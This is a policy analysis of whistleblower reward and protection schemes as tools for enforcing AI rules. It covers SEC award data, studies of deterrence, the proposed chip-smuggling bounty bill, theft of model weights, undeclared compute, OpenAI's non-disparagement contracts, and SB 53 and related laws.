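The total number of tips to the SEC is misleading because two people sent more than 14,000 of them in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* calculates that everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of 2023 and 2024. The same calculation gives about 15,000 for 2025. Tips from everyone else therefore grew by roughly a third in a year when awards collapsed, though few of these people could have known about the collapse when they reported.

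In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid 48 applicants for whistleblower awards and issued final denials to another 275, a success rate of about 15%. This rate is a better guide to an insider's chances than the ratio of people paid to tips received, which was 1 to 530 in fiscal 2024, because most tips are weak and most awards relate to tips from earlier years. The 15% rate may still understate a well-informed insider's chances, because some applicants had no plausible connection to the case. The SEC permanently barred five people in fiscal 2025 for repeated frivolous claims.

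The drop in awards has more than one possible cause. Debevoise suggests that the SEC examined claims more strictly in 2025. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from Whistleblower Network News, reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Awards recovered later in the year. Smoak (2026) still describes the agency's approach as "more stingy" than in the past in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, but sees strong official support for the programme. Smoak's law firm and Whistleblower Network News favour generous awards.

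Enforcement has declined more clearly. By National Law Review's count, the SEC brought 56% fewer actions in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2023, and the 2026 total was the lowest in more than three decades. Excluding money defendants had paid in other proceedings, the SEC won orders for about $860 million in fiscal 2026, compared with $2.7 billion on a similar basis the year before. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says such totals are not the most informative measure of the agency's work.

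Informants will feel the effect later. An award can't exceed 30% of the money collected, so $860 million in orders can support at most $258 million in awards, and only if the SEC collects every dollar and every case came from a tip. An AI programme that followed this model would also depend on a regulator's willingness to bring cases, which can change with the government. Companies still face some risk when enforcement slows because, as Debevoise points out, the time limit for bringing securities fraud cases extends beyond the current administration.

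### Do rewards expose and deter fraud?

Beri and Baker cite more than $4 billion in penalties that the SEC recovered through its whistleblower programme between 2010 and 2023. This total doesn't show how much the programme achieved, because the SEC might have discovered some of the violations without paying anyone, and because it leaves out any fraud the programme deterred.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act offers large rewards because the government pays so many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards encourage insiders to report fraud, but healthcare staff may also find it easier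 to recognise. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show how many stayed hidden.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of money by using US appeals court decisions that increased the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act. An appeals court's rulings bind only the courts in its own region, so a decision can change the incentive there but not elsewhere. The sample includes more than 5,000 lawsuits, according to Waters Kraus' *Do Cash-for-Whistleblower Programs Really Work?*

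Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations, and the government intervened in a higher share of the suits. The higher intervention rate is the most informative result, because the rate should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted baseless accusations. Longer investigations take up staff time, but they are harder to interpret, since the new cases could have been more serious or only harder to assess.

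In an earlier version of the paper, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of cases ended in a settlement and that whistleblowers had first reported internally in only half, which gives some cause for concern. But employees were less likely to use internal channels at companies with weak governance, and those companies were less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Many of the employees who went straight to the authorities may therefore have had good reason to.

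To test whether rewards prevent fraud, Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, had to overcome a different obstacle. As Berger and Lee explain in their own summary, the SEC's programme applied to all listed US companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group for comparison. They found one by using state laws. Some states already paid whistleblowers who exposed accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. A company in such a fund's portfolio therefore faced paid informants before the SEC's programme took effect in 2011, while other companies faced them for the first time. The estimated effect is

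(change at newly exposed companies) − (change at already exposed companies).

Subtracting the second change removes influences that affected both groups alike, such as the recovery from the financial crisis.

The study measured each company's F-score, an estimate of accounting fraud risk based mostly on its published accounts. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that the newly exposed companies lowered their scores more than the others did, by up to 22%. This is the best evidence that companies respond to the threat of paid informants. However, the F-score only estimates the risk of fraud, so a company could also lower its score by hiding fraud more skilfully. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of that protection from that of the rewards.

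In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had filed complaints under an earlier law that protected whistleblowers but did not pay them. After a complaint, these companies became less likely than comparable ones to misreport their finances, and they avoided tax less aggressively. So tips can improve a company's behaviour even without a reward. The study doesn't show how many more tips a reward would bring.

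Together, these studies make it likely that large rewards draw out useful information and prevent some fraud. They all concern offences that leave traces in accounts or invoices, and none measures the chance of detection p for a violator who takes great care to hide.

### What 30 cases suggest about insiders

Beri and Baker use their 30 cases to study what kind of person reports wrongdoing and how. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and come from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. Nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, leaving a field empty when the evidence was unclear.

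At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level staff or executives. Their average age was 45. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. This pattern is consistent with employees losing faith in internal channels, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent for at least 43%.

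Only four of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number partly to their choice of famous cases, since anonymous informants rarely become famous. Severe stress may also have kept some people from planning carefully. The sample leaves out people who stayed silent, so it cannot show how often money persuades someone to report.

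Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and its rules:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh the expected gain from breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation by employers and, ideally, look for it proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
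6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for example through endorsements by officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice body to help people decide whether they have grounds to report.

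The 30 cases support some of these better than others. Frequent retaliation and widespread doubt about whether a report would lead to action are good reasons for the third and ninth. The case for a large percentage relies more on economic theory and the SEC's record. Beri and Baker still suggest paying more than the SEC's 10–30% if sanctions are too small for that share to compensate AI staff for the careers they risk. They also advise introducing the programme gradually, because companies could cite a very generous one to resist other regulation, such as audits.

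### The case against paying

In 2014 two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, rejected paying whistleblowers after reviewing the US programmes for a parliamentary committee. They found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of tips. They also objected that rewards would benefit only a few whistleblowers and would be costly to administer.

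Later studies by Berger and Lee and by Dey and colleagues weigh against the complaint about evidence, though it was reasonable at the time. The objection that few people benefit still holds, since the SEC paid only 65 people in fiscal 2026. It matters less if the purpose is deterrence, because a company may fear an informant whom the SEC never pays.

British policy has since moved towards rewards. The Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, began offering informants 15–30% of the additional tax it collects in large cases, a scheme much like the IRS's.

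Critics in the United States worry more about the agency that receives the tips. Beri and Baker cite the legal scholar Alexander Platt's complaint that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. At the 2026 volume, each person would have to handle 520 to 870. An office with that workload may overlook a tip about a hidden data centre, and insiders who expect that will be less willing to risk their careers by reporting.

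*AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, an October 2024 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that the programme has handed part of law enforcement to a profitable private industry. One legal practice, led by a former SEC official, won about 20% of all award money through 2022. Companies can report competitors, and investors can bet against a company's shares before reporting it. The essay also argues that Congress can point to a programme that pays for itself while leaving the SEC understaffed. The largest award, $279 million, equalled nearly a third of the annual funding for the SEC's enforcement division.

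Schneier and Sanders add that tips have not led to more enforcement actions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of cases depends largely on how many the staff can handle, so good tips could lead the SEC to better cases without increasing the total. If tips deter violations, there would also be fewer left to punish. Dey and colleagues' result on government intervention tests the quality of tips more directly, though it comes from the False Claims Act, under which an informant usually has to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

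The warning about AI-written tips is more serious. Language models can search large collections of documents for possible violations and draft a complaint about each, at almost no cost to the sender. A company could send the SEC so many minor but genuine complaints about others in its industry that investigators take longer to reach its own violations. An AI developer would be unusually well equipped to do this.

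By November 2026 some of this seemed to be happening. Whistleblower lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually become "compelling" cases (Jarvis 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). The SEC nevertheless received slightly fewer tips in fiscal 2026 than the year before. Both could be true if, for example, the most prolific senders filed less while others filed more, or if lawyers had not yet filed many of the AI-assisted complaints. Very few people are needed to send a large number of tips, as the two who sent 12,000 in 2025 had already shown.

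One way to limit the problem is to bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, as the SEC can, but this doesn't stop people who send tips without claiming. The Californian requirement to have a lawyer would filter out some poor claims, since lawyers paid a share of the award have little reason to take hopeless ones, but it would also strengthen the private industry that Schneier and Sanders criticise. An easier option for an AI programme would be to ask for details that only an insider is likely to know, such as the location of a cluster or the internal name of a project, and check those first. It would then miss fewer real insiders, although an AI model can invent plausible details too.

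### How well the financial model fits AI

Some tips about AI developers already qualify for SEC awards. A developer that breaks a rule on training while telling investors it complies may be committing securities fraud. Debevoise notes that the SEC set up a unit in February 2025 that covers AI-related fraud, though by March 2026 the agency had brought only one such case under Chairman Atkins.

Among violations of AI rules themselves, those in which chips or money change hands most resemble financial violations. Buying thousands of chips and the electricity to run them produces contracts, invoices and bank transfers. An insider can tell investigators where to look, and they can confirm her account from a supplier's records years later. Undeclared use of a declared data centre leaves much less evidence, mostly logs that the developer controls, so the insider may have to supply far more of the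 proof herself.

Securities law also defines its offences more clearly. An accountant who sees invented sales can be fairly sure they are illegal, but an engineer may know that her employer is running a large job without knowing whether it has declared the job or whether the total computation exceeds a limit. Beri and Baker point out that staff may find it hard to judge whether a system counts as high-risk before anyone has released or used it. The advice body they propose would help only if the legislature had first written clear rules.

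A percentage award is attractive only if those rules carry large fines that the regulator can collect. The SEC's $1 million threshold would exclude any violation with a smaller penalty, however dangerous the violation. Beri and Baker's first recommendation therefore depends on their second.

Tips may also come too late. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in cases with a known end date, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fast enough for the SEC, which can fine a company and return money to investors long after a fraud began. But an AI developer can finish a prohibited training run within months and copy the weights, so a tip that arrives after a year may lead to a fine without preventing the harm.

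Insiders may still be more useful to an AI verifier than to the SEC. Investors who lose money have a reason to complain, and journalists and short sellers look for accounting fraud. A hidden training run costs investors nothing while it is under way and gives outsiders little to analyse. If the verifier's own checks miss it, the people working on it may be the only ones who can report it.

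## Rewards for reporting smuggled chips, hidden compute and theft

The United States has offered rewards for information about hidden nuclear weapons since 1955, and Congress is considering similar rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips. No US law specifically rewards people for exposing a secret training run on legally bought chips.

### Nuclear precedents

The Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955 dates from a time when American officials feared that an enemy might smuggle an atomic bomb into the country. It offers up to $500,000 for original information that leads the government to an atomic weapon, or material for one, illegally brought into or made in the United States. A 1974 amendment broadened the Act and renamed it the Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act, but left the maximum at $500,000, which in 1955 was worth roughly $6 million in today's money.

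No award under the Act is widely known. This is weak evidence about whether the offer works, since there may have been no smuggled weapon to report.

Two features of the Act would be useful in a programme for AI. The government pays from its own funds, so the informant doesn't have to wait for anyone to pay a fine. The Act also allows the government to admit a foreign informant and her immediate family as permanent residents, which gives an insider in a hostile country a way out. But the nuclear case is simpler, because private citizens have no lawful reason to own a bomb, whereas a hall with 10,000 AI chips looks the same whether or not the owner has declared it.

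Supporters of disarmament also wanted citizens to report on their own governments. *Inspection for Disarmament*, a 1958 study edited by Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, explored "inspection by the people". The physicist Leo Szilard wrote of large cash rewards for people who exposed secret violations of a disarmament agreement. These ideas remained proposals. Governments would have had to let citizens pass military secrets to outsiders, which most countries treat as treason, and a government planning to cheat would have had a strong reason to refuse.

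### What the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, often doesn't know where chips go after they leave the country. Grunewald (2025) adds in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that the company knew about a violation. Satellite images and shipping records rarely provide such evidence, but an employee who has read the company's emails might.

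The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, in the version passed on 20 May 2026, would have BIS reward people who report breaches of any export control under the main US export law, including the controls on AI chips. Foreign citizens could report on the same terms as Americans. This matters because, as IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* points out, most export violations occur abroad. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank that has recommended such a programme.)

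The bill denies awards to federal employees acting within their duties and to individuals on three US government blacklists. Working for a blacklisted company doesn't by itself disqualify someone, so an engineer at a listed Chinese firm could report her employer and still qualify. The award rules also don't exclude people who took part in the smuggling, although they generally bar payment for information obtained through a crime.

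Informants would report through a secure website or anonymously, for instance through a lawyer. The Secretary of Commerce could require them to reveal their identity before paying them, and would pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. The information would also have to be new to the Secretary and, as in the SEC's program, volunteered before any government official asked for it.

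The Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. The investigation would have no fixed deadline. Informants would receive updates at least every 90 days. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, incorrectly gives the interval as 30 days. Sixty days is quick for a government agency but slow compared with AI development. If someone reported a three-month training run on smuggled chips after its first month, BIS could wait until the day the run finished to open an investigation and still meet its deadline.

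If the information led to a fine, the informant could receive 10–30% of the amount collected. The Secretary would set the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, and people who reported jointly would split the award equally. An earlier version described by IAPS would have paid awards only when penalties exceeded $1 million. The Senate dropped that minimum, which gives people a reason to report smaller cases.

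Under the bill, the Secretary "may" pay informants, whereas the SEC must pay anyone who meets its conditions. The 10% floor therefore protects only the informants the Secretary chooses to reward. An engineer who expects a 50% chance of being refused payment for a successful tip should value the award at half what an SEC-style guarantee would be worth. BIS could ease some of this doubt by paying its first informants promptly, but those informants would have to report before BIS had a record of paying.

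Compliance staff face an extra hurdle. Some executives and auditors who handle a company's legal violations could not receive an award for information they learned in that role, unless one of three exceptions applied:

- they reasonably believed that a report was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm;
- they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation;
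- at least 120 days had passed since they reported the matter internally.

The first exception fits securities fraud better than chip smuggling, which can endanger national security without costing anyone money. A compliance officer who learned that smuggled chips would leave a warehouse the following week might have to choose between stopping the shipment and waiting four months to protect her award. The same exceptions also lift the bar on criminally obtained information, a feature that IAPS criticised in an earlier version as possibly too broad.

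### Where the money would come from

BIS can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the potential awards are large. According to IAPS, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC may face a $1 billion fine over chips it manufactured for Huawei. If BIS imposed and collected that sum, an eligible informant would receive

10–30% × $1 billion = $100–300 million.

Many smugglers could not pay such a fine. Grunewald notes that AI chips often pass through small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia. These companies may have few assets, and BIS may need a foreign government's help to penalise them. Suppose a shell company diverts servers worth $390 million. The maximum fine is $780 million, and the award could reach $234 million if BIS collected all of it, but if BIS can collect only $5 million, the informant gets at most $1.5 million.

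This problem is less serious if a large company is also responsible. Server makers, major distributors and TSMC have US assets or business that they want to keep. An informant therefore has a financial reason to look for evidence against the supplier as well as the reseller, for example a message in which a salesperson dismissed obvious signs that the customer was fake.

Fines collected because of whistleblowers' information would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would pay for awards and for staff to review tips. After all outstanding awards had been paid, it would also pay for other export enforcement. IAPS advised against this use because an agency that can spend the fines it collects has an incentive to pursue unjust ones. Money left at the end of each year, apart from what BIS expected to owe whistleblowers, would go to the Treasury.

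The fund might not help in a criminal case, because it receives fines from actions brought by the Secretary, while the Justice Department brings criminal prosecutions. The bill says the programme rewards information that leads to fines or forfeiture, but its rules on awards mention only fines. An informant who led agents to a warehouse of smuggled chips might therefore receive nothing if the agents seized the chips and the owner could not pay a fine.

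As a substitute for its own reward programme, BIS already encourages people with evidence of illegal exports to report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, which rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. IAPS explains that FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil fine from BIS alone isn't enough. Much chip smuggling may involve money laundering, but an informant could easily know about the chips without knowing about the payments.

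### The bill's status in December 2026

The Senate passed the bill unanimously. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved it in the spring, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. In June, Representative Thomas Kean proposed adding it to the House's annual defence bill in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

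The whistleblower bill doesn't appear to have made it into the final defence bill. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had approved three chip measures for inclusion: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act (on chip sales) and the Match Act (on chipmaking equipment). American Compass, a conservative policy group, asked for the same three. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) listed five measures but also omitted the whistleblower bill.

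Congress had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, so a late addition remained possible. Otherwise, the House would have to pass the bill separately before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Given the unanimous Senate vote, the omission seems to reflect other priorities more than opposition. But for now BIS cannot pay anyone under the bill, so potential informants have no reason to count on a reward.

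### Who knew about the smuggling

Grunewald describes three reported cases from 2024 in which smugglers moved a total of nearly 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $230 million, to China. Interviews with smugglers, procurement records and warehouse visits support these reports. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which would exceed some proposed limits on training.

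Estimates of the total are much weaker. A Chinese start-up founder estimated that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024, though the United States has never allowed their sale there. IAPS thinks smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into the country. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight networks that each made deals worth more than $100 million. One such deal per network would total at least $800 million, enough to buy about 32,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The higher estimates therefore depend on a lot of smuggling that nobody has documented.

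Smuggling thousands of chips involves many people. A distributor's staff take the order, freight companies move the servers and technicians install them. Not all of them know the shipment is illegal, but a technician in China who unpacks an H100 can infer that someone has probably broken US export rules, even if she doesn't know how the chip arrived or what her employer has told regulators. Rewards therefore suit chip smuggling better than undeclared training, where an insider may see nothing obviously wrong.

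In early 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. IAPS reports that the case began with an anonymous tip, which shows that some people will report chip smuggling without an American reward. The Senate's bill would have paid the tipster only if they had also given the information to the US Commerce Secretary and BIS had collected a fine.

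The Huawei case involved far more chips. Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits, from TSMC. IAPS estimates that these were enough for over a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. The research firm TechInsights uncovered the violation by taking apart a Huawei chip and recognising TSMC's work. It notified TSMC, which reported itself to US authorities, but by then millions of dies had reached China.

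IAPS suggests that the discovery could have earned a reward of up to $300 million. To qualify under the Senate's text, an individual would have had to report the finding to the Commerce Secretary before he learned of it elsewhere, and TechInsights instead told the company. But the bill covers information from independent analysis, so an engineer with a laboratory could earn a reward without working for a smuggler. An insider at one of the front companies might have reported sooner. Grunewald calculates that a report made when TSMC had manufactured only half the chips could still have earned more than $150 million.

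Grunewald describes a case in which servers worth about $300 million, containing nearly 9,000 H100s, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A reward would probably have helped less in this case. An employee of the company could have reported the servers to BIS, but her award would have depended on whether BIS could collect from an Indian company or prove that a larger supplier was at fault.

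Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US technology. The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and no finding of guilt has been reported.

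If the allegations are true, Megaspeed's staff could have had valuable evidence. But a listing without a fine would earn them no award, and facts the Commerce Department had already uncovered would no longer count as original. New evidence might still qualify, but if the Justice Department brought a criminal prosecution, it would be unclear whether the whistleblower fund received any money.

These cases give some support to the bill because they show that people outside the smuggling networks can learn about large diversions, and that some will report them without being paid. They don't show how many silent insiders a reward would persuade. The reward would appeal most to employees of companies with substantial US assets and least to the staff of small resellers, who may know the most.

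### Stolen model weights

Someone who reports a theft of model weights may know who stole them, or only that the developer neglected security or covered up the theft. Existing US programmes cover some of these cases, though mostly not by design.

| What the insider can reveal | Possible reward | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign government hackers stole the weights | State Department's Rewards for Justice | The developer may not count as critical infrastructure |
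| A colleague sold the weights | Justice Department pilot | Victims receive forfeited money first |
| The developer lied about its security | SEC or False Claims Act | The lie must have deceived investors or the government |
| The developer hid the theft | SEC | Hiding it may not have broken securities law |

Rewards for Justice offers up to $10 million for information about people who attack US critical infrastructure through computer networks on behalf of a foreign government. Like the nuclear reward, this one comes from public funds and doesn't depend on a fine. Of these programmes, it suits theft by a foreign state best, because American regulators are unlikely to collect much from that state's hackers.

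The Justice Department's pilot pays informants from assets forfeited by criminals. *DOJ Announces New Whistleblower Rewards Program and Enhanced Focus on AI-Related Risks* (Barkow, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024) reports that, under the terms first announced in March 2024, informants are paid only after all victims have been fully compensated, and only if they took no part in the crime. If an employee sold weights for $5 million and the developer proved a loss of $100 million, the developer would be entitled to the entire $5 million, leaving nothing for the informant. This may be the usual outcome, because stolen weights can be worth far more to the developer than the thief was paid for them.

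The developer could offer its own reward in such a case, since it wants to catch the thief. But it has no interest in paying someone to prove that it ignored security warnings. An insider with that evidence could get a reward only if the developer also misled investors or made false promises in a federal contract.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would help with stolen weights only if export controls covered them and taking them abroad broke those controls. Representative Julie Johnson's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposed a similar programme for defence exports, run by the State Department. That programme would also depend on whether the relevant controls covered the weights.

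Congress is also considering penalties for distillation, a way of copying a model without stealing its weights. A rival sends the model huge numbers of queries and trains its own system on the answers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would impose sanctions to discourage large-scale distillation, according to FDD Action. If it became law, someone who reported a company for violating those sanctions might qualify for a FinCEN reward. Information about the original copying would not necessarily qualify, because the copying would be grounds for sanctions rather than a violation of them.

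The biggest gap therefore concerns developers that know about a theft and don't report it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still pending in November, would protect employees who disclose security failures that could lead to theft. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill but mentions no payment to whistleblowers. A reward based on fines would first need a law requiring developers to report such thefts.

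### What a bounty for undeclared compute would need

The export bill comes closest to a general reward for reporting hidden compute where it covers overseas data centres. An employee who reported that her data centre had broken November's licensing rule on computing power for Chinese companies could qualify for an award even if no chips had moved. But the bill would not cover an American developer that bought its chips legally and trained a secret model in Texas, because the developer would not have broken an export rule.

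A bounty for that case needs a legal duty to declare compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters, with an initial threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any new duty would need a lower threshold to cover the smaller sites that satellites may miss. It would also have to count all the chips a developer controls, including rented ones, or a developer could avoid reporting by dividing a large cluster among subsidiaries. A separate duty would have to require developers to report what they used their declared chips for.

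The informant then needs a claim the verifier can check. For an undeclared site, the address and approximate number of chips may be enough, since investigators can look for power contracts and deliveries before they visit. For undeclared use of a declared site, she would need details such as the dates of the run, the number of chips and the false job name in the company's records. The verifier could compare these with the developer's declaration and power measurements.

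A whistleblower may not know what her employer has declared, because declarations would probably be confidential. The law should therefore require her to swear only to what she saw. If she truthfully reported 15,000 chips in a warehouse and the company turned out to have declared them, she would earn no reward but should not be accused of perjury. The verifier could identify such cases quickly by checking its own register, provided that the staff who handle tips have access to it.

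Finally, someone has to pay. Suppose that a regulator copied the export rule and set the maximum fine at twice the value of the chips. An undeclared cluster of 15,000 H100s at $25,000 each would be worth $375 million, so the maximum fine would be $750 million and the possible award

10–30% × $750 million = $75–225 million.

The engineer from the earlier example holds $5 million in shares and puts her chance of payment at 10%. A 20% award would have an expected value of $15 million for her, so she would have a strong financial reason to report even if she were certain to lose her job.

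The same rule would make the award too small for undeclared use. Suppose a developer secretly used the 10.8 million unaccounted chip-hours from the earlier example. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that time is worth $21.6 million, and a fine of twice its value would be $43.2 million. The engineer's expected award would fall to about $860,000, well below the value of her shares. Fines for undeclared use would need another basis, such as the developer's revenue or the cost of building the whole cluster.

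A developer could try to make even the larger fine uncollectable by putting the hidden cluster in a shell company. But the shell company would still need the chips, which the regulator could confiscate and sell. Selling 15,000 chips at half their original price would raise $187.5 million, and a 10% award would be $18.75 million. A compute bounty should therefore pay from forfeited hardware as well as fines. If the hardware was rented from an innocent supplier, the regulator would need the power to fine the developer that controlled it.

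The award would still take years if the developer fought the fine or forfeiture in court. A smaller fixed payment from public funds, as under the 1955 Act, could come as soon as the verifier confirmed the violation, and any percentage award could follow later. The engineer could use the fixed payment for legal fees and rent while the case went on.

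## Legal protection and safe channels for people who report

An engineer can earn a reward only by reporting, and her employer can often make that too costly. In the earlier example, she held $5 million in shares, saw a 50% chance of dismissal and expected an award of $1 million. Suppose that the law gives her a chance r of getting her shares back if the company dismisses her. Reporting then pays if

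$1 million > 0.5 × (1 − r) × $5 million,

which means that r must be above 60%. If dismissal were certain, r would have to be above 80%. Legal protection can therefore tip her decision without any increase in the reward, but only if she trusts it.

An employee who wants to report a concern also needs to know where to go. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes answers from an anonymous survey of AI staff. One person expected subtle penalties, rather than dismissal, for using official channels. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements. A few quotations can't show how common such fears are, but a reward programme wouldn't help the second person until someone corrected that belief.

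### How OpenAI's exit contracts kept staff quiet

A contract can silence insiders before they have anything to report. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign non-disclosure terms and non-disparagement terms, which bar criticism of the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms had no end date and barred even criticism based on public facts.

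OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI quickly apologised, promised not to enforce the agreements and later removed them. Sayidali and colleagues attribute this retreat to media coverage rather than the law, which gave Kokotajlo little protection.

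OpenAI's threat to take back what its staff already had was a way to keep them quiet without spending new money. By the earlier estimate, paying 200 people to stay quiet would cost a company $200 million if it had to match a gain from reporting of $1 million each.

In a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, OpenAI employees alleged that other contract terms made staff give up any whistleblower award and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The complaint was still unresolved when Wilson and colleagues described it in June 2025. The SEC's rule covers only reports to the SEC, so a reward programme for hidden compute would need a similar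 rule of its own.

OpenAI's promise doesn't bind other developers, and Bullock and Arnold point out that any of them could still propose such a contract. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee who can't afford a lawsuit may keep quiet anyway.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Three sets of rules apply, or would apply, specifically to AI staff. They differ in whom they protect and what those people may report, and none provides for a reward.

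| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage AI risks | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and substantial and specific dangers |
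| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, responsible managers | Employer, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, responsible managers |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal costs | Vary by country | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Reward | None | None | None |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires large AI developers to publish safety information. Its whistleblower protection is narrow, covering employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. An engineer who kept a secret cluster running would probably not qualify, though she might know more about the cluster than anyone on the safety team. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which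 covers ordinary employees but protects only reports of lawbreaking.

Reports of danger under SB 53 must also concern a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who has found 15,000 undeclared chips may not know whether they could cause harm on that scale.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 1047, vetoed by the governor in 2024, had defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose. Several industry associations opposed SB 53, but no individual AI company did so openly, and Anthropic supported it. Companies may have accepted the bill partly because its protections were narrower.

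*California SB 53* exempts reports by covered employees from the state's public records law, so neither a competitor nor the accused company can obtain them with a records request. The same exemption would suit any AI reporting channel.

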